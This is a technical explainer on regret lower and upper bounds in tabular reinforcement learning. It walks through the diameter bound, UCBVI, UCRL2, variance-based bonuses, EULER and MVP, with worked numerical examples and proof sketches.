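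For short episodes, the difference is much smaller than that factor suggests. In the ten-state example, the formula gives a regret of about 2,680 for the modified family and 3,180 with the waiting state. The rates differ by $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$, but waiting and walking take up six of the ten steps, which offsets most of the regret added by the extra arms. With H = 100 and everything else unchanged, the regrets are about 37,000 and 182,000, respectively.

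Jin and colleagues' version of the larger lower bound exceeds an upper bound that earlier work had proved for one algorithm. As they pointed out, the two results don't conflict, because the upper bound assumes that transitions are the same at every step, while the lower bound allows them to differ.

### The diameter bound

The episodic results build on an earlier one about agents that are never reset. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) studies a single run of T steps and defines regret as T times the best achievable average reward per step, minus the reward the agent collects. Without resets, a mistake can leave the agent in a state that takes many steps to get back from. The diameter D measures how long such a trip can take. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average; D is the largest of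 these average travel times. If some state can't be reached from another at all, D is infinite, and a single bad step may reduce the agent's reward on every later step. Resets prevent this in the episodic setting, where a mistake can reduce reward only until the episode ends.

Their lower bound holds for S and A of at least 10, $D \ge 20\log_A S$ and T ≥ DSA. For every algorithm there is a problem with expected regret of at least

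$$0.015\,\sqrt{DSAT}.$$

With S = A = 10, D = 20 and ten million steps, that is about 2,100.

The construction again has two states, a low one that pays 0 and a high one that pays 1. In the high state, every action moves the agent to the low state with probability p = 4/D. In the low state, every action moves the agent to the high state with probability p, except for one secret action that does so with probability p + η. An agent that never finds the secret action spends half its time in each state. The best policy spends a fraction (p + η)/(2p + η) of its time in the high state, which is about η/(4p) more than half when η is small. Jaksch and colleagues take about S/2 copies of this pair, put the secret action in only one of them, and join the low states in a tree so that the agent can travel between copies. The condition on D leaves room for the tree, much as H ≥ 3d does in the episodic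 family. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable in this setting, because the diameter of any problem with S states and A actions is at least $\log_A S - 3$.

It takes about p/η² tries to tell the secret action from an ordinary one, and there are of order SA candidates. A run of T steps is therefore too short to find it when η is of order $\sqrt{SAp/T}$. The regret is then of order

$$T\cdot\frac{\eta}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{SAT}{p}},$$

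and since 1/p is of order D, this is $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

An episodic problem becomes a run without resets if one treats the end of an episode as a jump back to the start and labels every state with its step, which turns S states into HS. Domingues and colleagues note that, among the states an agent can reach, the diameter is at most 2H. Replacing S with HS and D with H turns $\sqrt{DSAT}$ into

$$\sqrt{H\cdot HS\cdot A\cdot T} = H\sqrt{SAT} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

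Without the labels, only D changes, and the result is $\sqrt{HSAT} = \sqrt{H^2SAK}$, the rate for transitions that are the same at every step.

This gives the right answers but does not prove them for episodic problems. The theorem guarantees only that some problem with HS states and diameter of order H is hard, and that problem may not be episodic. Jin and colleagues sketched an episodic version that runs the two-state chain for H steps per episode, with a different secret action at each step. Each step is then observed only T/H times in T steps, which produces the factor of $\sqrt H$. They omitted the formal proof, calling it an easy exercise, and Domingues and colleagues published one using the tree family two years later.

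For runs without resets, the exponent of D remained in dispute for longer. The algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues has regret of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms, which leaves a gap of $\sqrt{DS}$ to the lower bound. They conjectured that the lower bound had the right exponents. In 2009 Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari had claimed a lower bound that looked stronger, with a quantity related to the diameter, but smaller, outside the square root. Jaksch and colleagues replied that this quantity is only $\sqrt D$ in the example behind the claim, so the two bounds coincide there. In *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) found that standard techniques don't support Bartlett and Tewari's claim. They proposed treating the published theorem as a conjecture and offered the opposite conjecture, that the $\sqrt{DSAT}$ lower bound can't be improved. A later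 algorithm reaches that rate up to logarithmic factors, which confirms their conjecture.

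## UCBVI: planning with an optimistic model

To attain these lower bounds, an agent has to learn about every combination of step, state and action without wasting episodes on those it already knows well. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduced UCBVI, short for "upper confidence bound value iteration", the first algorithm to match the bounds up to logarithmic factors for large K. Value iteration here means backward induction. The agent estimates a model of the environment from its own experience, adds an exploration bonus to every reward in the model, and plays the best policy in the resulting model.

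### The algorithm

The version below is for step-dependent transitions and uses Zamir and colleagues' compact form. Before each episode k, the agent takes these steps.

1. For every step h, state s and action a, count the earlier episodes in which the agent took a in s at step h. Call this number $N_h^k(s,a)$, and let $N_h^k(s,a,s')$ be the number of those episodes in which the next state was s'.
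2. Form the empirical model $\hat P_h^k(s'\mid s,a) = N_h^k(s,a,s')/N_h^k(s,a)$.
3. Compute a bonus $b_h^k(s,a)$ that shrinks as $N_h^k(s,a)$ grows. The simplest is of order $H/\sqrt{N_h^k(s,a)}$, times a logarithm.
4. Run backward induction on the empirical model. Start from $V_{H+1}^k = 0$. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1, let $\bar v_h^k(s,a)$ be the average of $V_{h+1}^k$ over the possible next states, weighted by their estimated probabilities from step 2, and set

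$$Q_h^k(s,a) = \min\Big\{H-h+1,\; \bar v_h^k(s,a) + b_h^k(s,a) + r_h(s,a)\Big\}, \qquad V_h^k(s) = \max_a Q_h^k(s,a).$$

5. Play the episode, taking the action with the largest $Q_h^k$ in each state, and add the observed transitions to the counts.

The cap H − h + 1 is the most any policy can earn in the remaining steps, and an untried action gets this value. The original algorithm assumes transitions are the same at every step, so it pools the counts across steps. It also never raises an estimate from one episode to the next, which matters later in the proof.

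Backward induction carries bonuses from later steps to earlier ones, so the agent can plan a route to states and actions it knows little about. On the combination lock, an untried action at step 15 has the largest possible value, which backward induction passes to the states and actions that lead there. The agent then plays the 14 correct actions it has already found and tries the new one in the same episode.

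Azar and colleagues note that, without changing the order of the regret, the agent can wait to recompute its policy until the counts have grown substantially, rather than replanning before every episode.

### One update with numbers

In the two-step problem from the first section, action a gives a reward of 0.4 and stays in x, while action b gives no reward but leads to y with probability 0.7. Step 2 is worth 0.4 in x and 1 in y. The agent knows the rewards, so it needs no bonus at the last step. Suppose it has tried a 40 times and b 10 times, and b led to y 6 times. We use a bonus of $0.5/\sqrt N$ to keep the numbers simple.

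| Action | Tries | Value in the empirical model | Bonus | $Q_1^k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.800 | 0.079 | 0.879 |
| b | 10 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.760 | 0.158 | 0.918 |

The bonus makes the agent play b. Without the bonus, the agent would choose a. Playing a reveals nothing about b, so the agent would never correct its estimate of b and would lose 0.02 in every later episode.

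Suppose b now leaves the agent in x. The estimated chance of reaching y falls to 6/11, which lowers the value of b in the model to 0.727. The bonus for b falls to 0.151, for a total of 0.878. This is just below the total for a, so the agent plays a. After two plays of a, its bonus is down to 0.077, and the agent goes back to b.

The bonuses in the theorems are much larger. Azar and colleagues use $7HL/\sqrt N$, where L is $\log(5SAT/\delta)$. For this problem with 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, L is about 16, and the bonus stays above the cap of 2 until the agent has tried an action more than 12,000 times, so the estimates for both actions would stay at the cap for the whole run. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) reduces the factor 7 to 2, which lowers the required number of tries to about 1,100.

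### Why the estimates are optimistic

The regret proof first shows that, with high probability, $V_h^k(s) \ge V_h^*(s)$ for every step $h$, state $s$ and episode $k$. We write $P_hV(s,a) = \sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ for the expected value of $V$ at the next state, and drop the arguments when they are clear.

Each time the agent takes action a in state s at step h, it draws a next state, and $V_{h+1}^*$ of that state is a number between 0 and H. The average of N such draws is $\hat PV_{h+1}^*$, and its mean is $PV_{h+1}^*$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two differ by at most

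$$b = H\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2N}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{2HSAK}{\delta},$$

for all steps, states, actions and possible counts at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The logarithm contains HSAK because that is the number of statements that must hold together. The counts are random, so the bound has to cover every value that each of them could take.

Optimism then follows by backward induction. At step H + 1 both value functions are zero. If $V_{h+1}^k \ge V_{h+1}^*$, then

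$$r_h + \hat PV_{h+1}^k + b \;\ge\; r_h + \hat PV_{h+1}^* + b \;\ge\; r_h + PV_{h+1}^* = Q_h^*.$$

The first inequality holds because an average over next states can't fall when the values being averaged rise. The second is the Hoeffding bound. Clipping preserves optimism because $Q_h^*$ never exceeds H − h + 1.

### From optimism to a sum of bonuses

Since $V_1^k(s_1^k)$ is at least the optimal value, the regret of episode k is at most

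$$V_1^k(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1^k),$$

the amount by which the agent overestimates its own policy. This is the reason for using optimism. The optimal policy, about which the agent may know little, no longer appears in the expression. What remains concerns only the policy the agent plays, and the agent collects data on that policy in the same episode.

Let $g_h$ be the overestimate at the state the agent reaches at step h, so that $g_h = V_h^k(s_h^k) - V_h^{\pi^k}(s_h^k)$. The rewards cancel, and adding and subtracting $V^*$ gives

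$$g_h \le b + (\hat P-P)V_{h+1}^* + (\hat P-P)(V_{h+1}^k - V_{h+1}^*) + P(V_{h+1}^k - V_{h+1}^{\pi^k}).$$

The second term is at most b, by the Hoeffding bound. The last term is the average overestimate at the next state, which equals $g_{h+1}$ plus mean-zero noise.

The third term is harder. The agent computes $V_{h+1}^k$ from past data that may depend on the same transitions as $\hat P$, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to their product. Azar and colleagues treat likely and unlikely next states separately. Up to constants, the error in the estimated probability of a next state y is $\sqrt{P(y)L/N}$. If the expected number of visits $N P(y)$ is at least $H^2L$, that error is at most a fraction 1/H of P(y). Otherwise it is at most $HL/N$, and since $V^k - V^*$ is at most H, all S states together contribute at most $SH^2L/N$. Therefore

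$$g_h \le \Big(1+\frac1H\Big)g_{h+1} + 2b + \text{noise} + O\Big(\frac{SH^2L}{N}\Big).$$

The factor 1 + 1/H compounds to at most e ≈ 2.72 over H steps, so up to a constant factor, the regret is at most the sum of the bonuses along the paths the agent took, plus the noise and the terms in 1/N.

The noise consists of HK terms with mean zero, each at most of order H, so with high probability it adds up to about $\sqrt{H^3K}$. To sum the bonuses, group the visits by combination of step, state and action. If the agent visits one combination N times in total, its bonuses there are proportional to $1, 1/\sqrt2, \dots, 1/\sqrt N$, and these add up to at most $2\sqrt N$. There are HSA combinations and HK visits altogether. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the $\sqrt N$ is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives

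$$\sum_{k,h}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_h^k(s_h^k,a_h^k)}} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{HSA\cdot HK} = 2H\sqrt{SAK}.$$

The agent's first visit to each combination of state, action and step has N = 0 and adds at most H to the regret, for a total of at most $H^2SA$. With S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and a million episodes, there are 200 combinations. If the agent visits them equally often, each gets 50,000 visits, and the average of $1/\sqrt N$ over the remaining visits is about 0.009.

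Multiplying by H, the scale of the bonus, gives regret of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK} = \sqrt{H^4SAK}$, a factor $\sqrt H$ above the lower bound. If transitions are the same at every step, the same HK visits are spread over only SA combinations, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, again a factor $\sqrt H$ above the lower bound for that case. The 1/N terms sum to only a logarithm per combination, so they add $H^3S^2A$ with step-dependent transitions and $H^2S^2A$ without, neither of which grows with K except through logarithms.

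### UCRL2 and the cost of a whole transition vector

In the proof above, $S$ appears under the square root only because there are $HSA$ combinations to learn about. The regret bounds of earlier algorithms had a second factor of $\sqrt S$. The main example is UCRL2, which Jaksch and colleagues designed for a single run without resets.

UCRL2 is optimistic about the model. It maintains a set of plausible transition probabilities around the empirical ones. After N tries of an action, and at time t, the set contains every distribution $\tilde p$ over next states with

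$$\sum_{s'}\big|\tilde p(s') - \hat p(s')\big| \le d = \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{N}}.$$

With high probability the true model is in the set, so the predicted reward of the best policy in the best plausible model is at least as high as the true reward of the optimal policy. The agent finds that model and policy together by a modified form of value iteration. In every update it moves probability d/2 from the next states with the lowest values to the one with the highest. It then follows the policy until the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled, and replans.

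In the two-step example, with an estimated chance of 0.6 that b leads to y and d = 0.4, the most favourable model has a chance of 0.8. The value of b is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Adding a bonus of 0.12 to the empirical value of 0.76 would give the same number. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this equivalence is general. For a broad class of distance measures, planning over a set of plausible models is the same as backward induction on the empirical model with the bonus

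$$\max_{\tilde p\,\in\,\text{set}}\;\sum_{s'}\big(\tilde p(s')-\hat p(s')\big)V_{h+1}(s').$$

For UCRL2's set this is at most d/2 times the difference between the highest and lowest next values. We can therefore read UCRL2 as UCBVI with a bonus of order $H\sqrt{S/N}$ instead of $H/\sqrt N$.

The extra $\sqrt S$ arises because UCRL2's set has to be accurate for every possible value function, while UCBVI's bonus only has to be accurate for $V^*$. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and $V^*$ is 10 in half of them and 0 in the rest. After 10,000 tries, the estimated average of $V^*$ has a standard error of 0.05. The absolute errors in the 100 probabilities add up to about 0.08, so the estimated average of some function with values between 0 and 10 is off by 0.4, eight times as much. That function depends on the data, because it is high exactly where the agent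 overestimated the probability. The agent doesn't know $V^*$, but $V^*$ is fixed before the agent collects any data.

Covering every function makes the proof simpler because it also covers the data-dependent $V^k$, so no correction term is necessary. The correction term that UCBVI needs brings back the additional factor of S, in a part of the bound that doesn't grow with K.

The analysis of UCRL2 also has to bound the range of the next values, but it has no fixed episode length to use as the bound. Jaksch and colleagues show that the range is at most the diameter D. An agent can travel from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, missing at most D in reward, so no state can be worth over D more than another. Their final bound is $34DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$. In an episodic problem H takes the place of D, and the rate is $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK}$ for transitions that are the same at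 every step and $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$ for step-dependent ones.

### Variances along an episode

The remaining factor of $\sqrt H$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the next value. Bernstein's inequality also uses its variance. An average of N draws with variance $\sigma^2$ and range H strays from its mean by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ell}{N}} + \frac{2H\ell}{3N}.$$

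In the two-step problem, the next value after b is 1 or 0.4, with variance 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6² ≈ 0.076. Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes the largest variance possible for a range of length $H$, which here is $H^2/4 = 1$.

A single step can have a variance of order $H^2$. It does in the tree family of the previous section, where one coin flip at a leaf decides whether the agent earns a reward on each of the remaining steps. But this cannot happen at every step of an episode. For any policy π, the total reward of an episode differs from its expected value by

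$$\sum_{h=1}^H r_h - V_1^\pi(s_1) = \sum_{h=1}^H\Big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1}) - P_hV_{h+1}^\pi(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

because $V_h^\pi(s_h) = r_h + P_hV_{h+1}^\pi$ and the sum telescopes. Each bracket is the surprise at one transition. It has mean zero given everything that happened before, so the brackets are uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H \mathrm{Var}_{P_h}\big(V_{h+1}^\pi\big)\Big] = \mathrm{Var}_\pi\Big(\sum_{h=1}^H r_h\Big) \le H^2.$$

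Bounding each step separately would give $H^3$. In the tree family, the leaf contributes all the variance and every other step contributes none.

With a bonus of $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/N}$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now separates the variances from the counts. For step-dependent transitions,

$$\sum_{k,h}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{N}} \le \sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\mathrm{Var}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\frac1N} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{H^2K}\,\sqrt{HSA\log K} = \sqrt{H^3SAK\log K},$$

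which is the lower bound times a logarithmic factor.

The identity holds for the value function of the policy that the agent plays, but the estimation error involves the variance of $V^*$. Azar and colleagues show that the two sums of variances differ by at most about $2H^2U$, where $U$ is the regret bound. This gives an inequality of the form $U \lesssim \sqrt{HSA(H^2K + H^2U)}$, and solving it for $U$ adds only a term of order $H^3SA$.

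The variance bonus also complicates the proof of optimism. The agent doesn't know $V^*$, so it has to use the variance of its own estimate $V^k$, and a higher estimate can have a lower variance. Suppose two next states are equally likely and $V^*$ is 0 in one and 10 in the other, a variance of 25. If the agent has yet to learn that the first state is bad and its estimate is 10 for both, the variance it computes is zero, and the bonus is too small. Azar and colleagues therefore add a correction:

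$$b = \sqrt{\frac{8L\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V_{h+1}^k)}{N}} + \frac{14HL}{3N} + \sqrt{\frac{8}{N}\sum_{y}\hat P(y)\min\Big\{\frac{100^2H^3S^2AL^2}{N'_{h+1}(y)},\,H^2\Big\}}.$$

Here $N'_{h+1}(y)$ is the number of earlier visits to state y at step h + 1. The fraction inside the minimum is an upper bound on $(V_{h+1}^k(y)-V_{h+1}^*(y))^2$. The proof applies the regret argument to only the episodes that pass through y at that step, which bounds the total overestimate there. The estimates never rise from one episode to the next, so the latest one has the smallest error, which is at most the average. The bound at step h + 1 then establishes optimism at step h, and the induction continues.

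### The bounds and their constants

Up to constants and logarithms, the bounds are as follows. The row for UCBVI with the Hoeffding bonus uses the simple proof above.

| Algorithm | Same transitions at every step | Step-dependent transitions |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK}$ | $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$ |
| UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus | $\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^2S^2A$ | $\sqrt{H^4SAK} + H^3S^2A$ |
| UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | $\sqrt{H^2SAK} + \sqrt{H^3K} + H^2S^2A$ | $\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A$ |
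| Lower bound | $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ |

Azar and colleagues proved the bounds for transitions that are the same at every step, where the extra term $\sqrt{H^3K}$ comes from the noise and is negligible if SA ≥ H. For step-dependent transitions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, give the bound in the last column and note that it matches the lower bound only when K is at least of order $H^3S^3A$. For S = 10, A = 2 and H = 10, that is two million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The next section describes how later algorithms removed this requirement on K and the logarithms.

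With the constants included, the theorem says nothing about runs of practical length. Drago and colleagues, who also found a missing factor of e in the original analysis, prove that for transitions that are the same at every step the regret is at most

$$24eL\sqrt{HSAT} + 616eH^2S^2AL^2 + 4e\sqrt{H^2TL}, \qquad L = \log\frac{5HSAT}{\delta},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same S, A and H, and δ = 0.01, this falls below HK, the largest possible regret, only after about five billion episodes.

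The algorithm itself learns much sooner. Drago and colleagues ran it on random problems with three states, three actions and episodes of 5 or 10 steps, for up to a million episodes. The Bernstein versions had far lower regret than the Hoeffding version and than MVP, a later algorithm with a better guarantee. On RiverSwim, a standard exploration test in which the agent must swim against a current to reach the large reward, MVP's regret was still growing linearly at the end of the run, while UCBVI's had flattened.

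But these results are weak evidence for the variance argument. In the random problems, the correction term in the bonus starts to shrink only after hundreds of millions of visits to a state, so it stayed at its cap of order $H/\sqrt N$ throughout. The Hoeffding bonus is larger than this cap by a constant and by the logarithmic factor L, which is roughly 20 here, and much of the measured advantage probably comes from L. Constant factors in the bonus also affect the regret. When Drago and colleagues shrank the main terms of the Bernstein bonus by a factor of $\sqrt2$, the measured regret fell by a factor of 1.87. One would expect a factor of about 2, because on a fixed problem the number of times a bad action is tried grows with the square of the bonus, as in the UCB proof.

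### EULER: regret that adapts to the variance

The worst case for the variance argument is an episode whose total reward is close to a coin flip between 0 and H. Many problems are much less random. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) introduces EULER, an algorithm whose regret is lower on these less random problems, even though the agent doesn't know in advance that it faces one.

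EULER computes two value functions by backward induction, an upper estimate $\overline V$ and a lower estimate $\underline V$. The bonus again uses the variance of the upper estimate, but the correction is now

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\sum_{y}\hat P(y)\big(\overline V_{h+1}(y) - \underline V_{h+1}(y)\big)^2},$$

up to logarithms, plus a term of order H/N. Since $V^*$ lies between the two estimates, the standard deviation of $\overline V$ can differ from that of $V^*$ by at most the square root in this formula. The agent reads the size of the correction off its own estimates, whereas UCBVI relies on a worst-case formula with a constant of 100². The correction shrinks as the estimates approach each other, and what remains of the bonus is close to what an agent that knew $V^*$ and the true variances would use.

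Let $\sigma^2$ be the largest variance of the reward plus the next optimal value, over all states, actions and steps, and let G be the most reward that any policy can collect in one episode. For transitions that are the same at every step, Zanette and Brunskill prove that the regret is, up to logarithms, at most

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{\sigma^2HSAK},\; G\sqrt{SAK}\big\} + S^2A H^2 + S^{3/2}A H^{5/2}.$$

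Since G is at most H, the second expression in the minimum is never worse than UCBVI's leading term.

If the environment is deterministic, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the part that grows with $\sqrt K$ disappears. It also disappears for the combination lock, where a wrong action leads to a random state, because all the states it can lead to are worth nothing and so the next value has no variance. The lock's transitions depend on the step, but labelling each state with its step extends the bound to it. A problem with random transitions is therefore not hard in this sense if the randomness doesn't affect the reward still to come.

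In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal asked how regret depends on episode length when the total reward per episode is at most 1, as in a task with a single reward for reaching a goal. The bound in terms of G gives a partial answer. With G = 1, its leading term is $\sqrt{SAK}$, the same as for a bandit with SA arms, and does not depend on H, even though the agent makes more decisions in longer episodes. The lower-order terms still depend on H, so K must be large for the bound to show that long episodes are no harder than short ones.

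## MVP and MORE-UCBVI: removing the start-up cost and the logarithms

The regret bounds for UCBVI and EULER contain terms that do not grow with $K$, such as UCBVI's $H^3S^2A$. The burn-in is the number of episodes needed before the $\sqrt K$ term dominates these terms, and it can be far more than anyone could realistically run.

With S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and step-dependent transitions, the optimal rate $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ drops below HK, the largest possible regret, once K exceeds HSA = 200 episodes. The table compares this rate with the bounds for UCBVI and for MVP, a 2021 algorithm whose extra term is $H^2S^2A$. The table ignores constants and logarithms and caps each bound at HK.

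| Episodes K | Largest possible regret | Optimal rate | MVP (2021) | UCBVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 6,300 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 63,000 | 83,000 | 263,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 200,000 | 220,000 | 400,000 |

The MVP bound reaches the optimal rate, up to a factor of 2, at $S^3AH$ = 20,000 episodes, and the UCBVI bound does so at $S^3AH^3$ = 2,000,000. At 2,000 episodes neither bound is better than the trivial one. Zhang and colleagues explain that nobody knew what regret was achievable in this early range. Either the algorithms (or their analyses) were wasteful, or the lower bound was too low. Pierre Ménard and colleagues had conjectured in 2021 that the lower bound was right for every K.

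The factor $S^2$ comes from the size of the model. UCBVI and MVP estimate the probability of each next state for every combination of step, state and action, which is $HS^2A$ numbers. With 1,000 states, two actions and ten steps, $HSA$ is 20,000. After 20,000 episodes, the agent has tried each combination ten times on average. Ten tries can reach at most ten of the 1,000 possible next states, so the estimated probabilities of at least 990 are zero. An algorithm with no burn-in has to choose good actions even with a model this inaccurate.

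### A bonus that keeps the update monotone

Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du introduced MVP ("monotonic value propagation") as a refinement of UCBVI with a simpler bonus. UCBVI needs its large correction term because raising the value estimates can lower their variance, which shrinks the bonus. MVP instead ensures that when the estimates rise, the average next value rises by at least as much as the bonus falls.

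A simplified version of its bonus takes the larger of two terms:

$$b = \max\Big\{c\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{N}},\; c^2\,\frac{H\ell}{N}\Big\},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimated next value in the empirical model, $\ell$ is a logarithm and c is a constant. Suppose the estimate for next state y rises by a small amount x. The average next value rises by $\hat P(y)x$. The standard deviation falls by at most $\hat P(y)xH/\hat\sigma$, so the first term falls by at most

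$$\hat P(y)\,x\cdot\frac{cH}{\hat\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{N}}.$$

If the first term is larger, then $\hat\sigma \ge cH\sqrt{\ell/N}$, and the bonus falls by at most $\hat P(y)x$. If the second term is larger, the bonus does not depend on the estimate. Either way, the sum of the average and the bonus does not fall.

In the earlier example, two equally likely next states have true values 0 and 10. If $c\sqrt{\ell/N}$ is 0.2, the true values give an average of 5 and a bonus of 1, for a total of 6. If the agent wrongly believes that both states are worth 10, the variance is zero and the bonus shrinks to 0.4, but the total rises to 10.4.

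Optimism now follows by the same induction as for the Hoeffding bonus. Replacing $V_{h+1}^k$ by the smaller $V_{h+1}^*$ can only lower the update, and Bernstein's inequality applies to $V_{h+1}^*$ because it doesn't depend on the data. The correction with its constant of 100² is gone. (The version of MVP that Zhang and colleagues analyse adds the two terms, with multipliers of about 51 and 60, and has a third term for random rewards.)

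### Long episodes with a total reward of at most 1

MVP also answered the question that Jiang and Agarwal had raised about long episodes. Lee and Oh (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism*, give its bound for step-independent transitions as $H\sqrt{SAK} + HS^2A$, up to logarithms, when the total reward of an episode is at most H. If the total is at most 1 instead, every reward shrinks by a factor of H, and the bound becomes

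$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^2A.$$

The episode length appears only inside the logarithms, so researchers call the result horizon-free. EULER's leading term was already $\sqrt{SAK}$ in this case, but its other terms grew with H. With S = 10, A = 2 and H = 1,000, those terms total about 2.2 million, compared with 200 for MVP.

Horizon-free regret is possible because a longer episode also supplies more data. The transitions are the same at every step, so all H steps provide data about the same SA state–action pairs. The variance of an episode's total reward is at most 1 for any H. In the Cauchy–Schwarz step of the previous section, the variances sum to order K and the count terms to order SA, so H drops out.

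If the transitions differ from step to step, the agent must learn them for HSA combinations of step, state and action, and each observation gives information about only one combination. Dividing the usual lower bound by H gives $\sqrt{HSAK}$, which grows with the episode length, so no algorithm can be horizon-free in that case.

### Why the model and the value estimates depend on each other

Zhang and colleagues removed the remaining burn-in for step-dependent transitions. The obstacle is one term in the regret, the total effect of the model's errors on the agent's own value estimates:

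$$\sum_{k,h}\big(\hat P_h^k - P_h\big)V_{h+1}^k(s_h^k,a_h^k).$$

Because $\hat P_h^k$ and $V_{h+1}^k$ are computed from the same history, the UCBVI proof replaces $V_{h+1}^k$ with the fixed function $V_{h+1}^*$ and bounds the difference separately. This works well late in a run, when the two value functions are close. Early on they can differ by as much as $H$, and the crude bound on their difference produces the burn-in.

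With step-dependent transitions, the dependence between the model at step h and $V_{h+1}^k$ is weaker than it looks. A simulator could draw K next states for every combination of step, state and action before learning begins and put them in separate piles. Each time the agent tried a combination, it would take the next draw from that pile, and its observations would have the same distribution as before. The model at step h then comes from the piles for step h, and $V_{h+1}^k$ comes from the piles for later steps, which are independent of them.

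The transition data at step h and the value estimate $V_{h+1}^k$ are linked through the visit counts, which record how many samples the agent has used from each pile. If an action at step h happened to lead to state y unusually often, the agent has more data about y at step h + 1, which changes the bonus there and therefore $V_{h+1}^k(y)$. If all the visit counts were fixed in advance, this link would disappear and standard inequalities such as Bernstein's would apply. Because they are not, the proof has to establish the bound for every possible history of counts at once, and this union bound introduces the logarithm of the number of histories.

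For UCBVI that number is far too large. At each step of each episode the agent visits one of SA state–action pairs, so there can be up to $(SA)^{HK}$ histories. In the example with about a million episodes ($K = 2^{20}$), the logarithm of this number is 31 million. The logarithm grows in proportion to K, and so would the resulting regret bound.

### Profiles

The modified MVP changes its model rarely enough to keep the union bound manageable. The agent updates the estimate for a combination only when the number of visits to it reaches a power of two. It then recomputes all its value estimates and keeps the new policy until some other count reaches a power of two. The rule goes back to UCRL2, and the 2021 version of MVP already had a similar one. Zhang and colleagues changed it so that each new estimate uses only the visits since the previous update. At the 64th visit, for instance, the agent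 uses visits 33 to 64 and discards the rest. This wastes only a constant factor of the data, and each estimate comes from a fixed block of samples.

To know which blocks the agent is using, it is enough to know how many updates each combination has had. Zhang and colleagues call the list of these numbers for one episode its profile, and the lists for all K episodes the total profile. In the example, a profile is a list of 200 numbers, each of which rises by one at a time and never exceeds about 20. The number of total profiles is therefore at most

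$$(4HSAK)^{HSA\log_2 K + 1},$$

whose logarithm is about 82,000 for K = 2²⁰, instead of 31 million. It is of order HSA, up to logarithms, and hardly grows with K.

That is just small enough. For one fixed total profile, the sum of the model errors exceeds roughly $\sqrt{M\sum\mathrm{Var}}$ with probability of order $e^{-M}$, where the inner sum adds up the variances of the next value over all steps and episodes. To cover every profile, M has to be of order HSA. The variances add up to order $H^2K$, as in the UCBVI proof. So the sum of the errors is at most of order

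$$\sqrt{HSA\cdot H^2K} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

The proof never replaces $V_{h+1}^k$ by $V_{h+1}^*$ here, so it doesn't have to wait for the two to come close. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{H^3SAK\,\log^5\tfrac{HSAK}{\delta}},\; HK\Big\}$$

for every K ≥ 1. Up to logarithms, this is the lower bound over the whole range, as Ménard and colleagues had conjectured.

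The logarithms and constants are large, however. The proof uses the trivial bound HK whenever K is below HSA times a factor of $4000(\log_2K)^3\log(3HSA)\log(1/\delta')$, where δ′ is a much smaller probability than δ. With S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound is therefore trivial for roughly the first 40 trillion episodes. "No burn-in" refers to how the threshold grows with the size of the problem, as HSA times logarithms instead of $S^3AH^3$. On a problem with ten states, the result gives no practical guarantee beyond those of the older bounds.

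It is also not known whether UCBVI itself needs a long burn-in. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has proved a lower bound for UCBVI, so the slow start may come from the proofs rather than the algorithm. They still see a practical advantage in MVP because its agent rarely changes policy. In the example, it changes policy at most about 4,000 times in a million episodes, which matters if each change costs money or needs approval.

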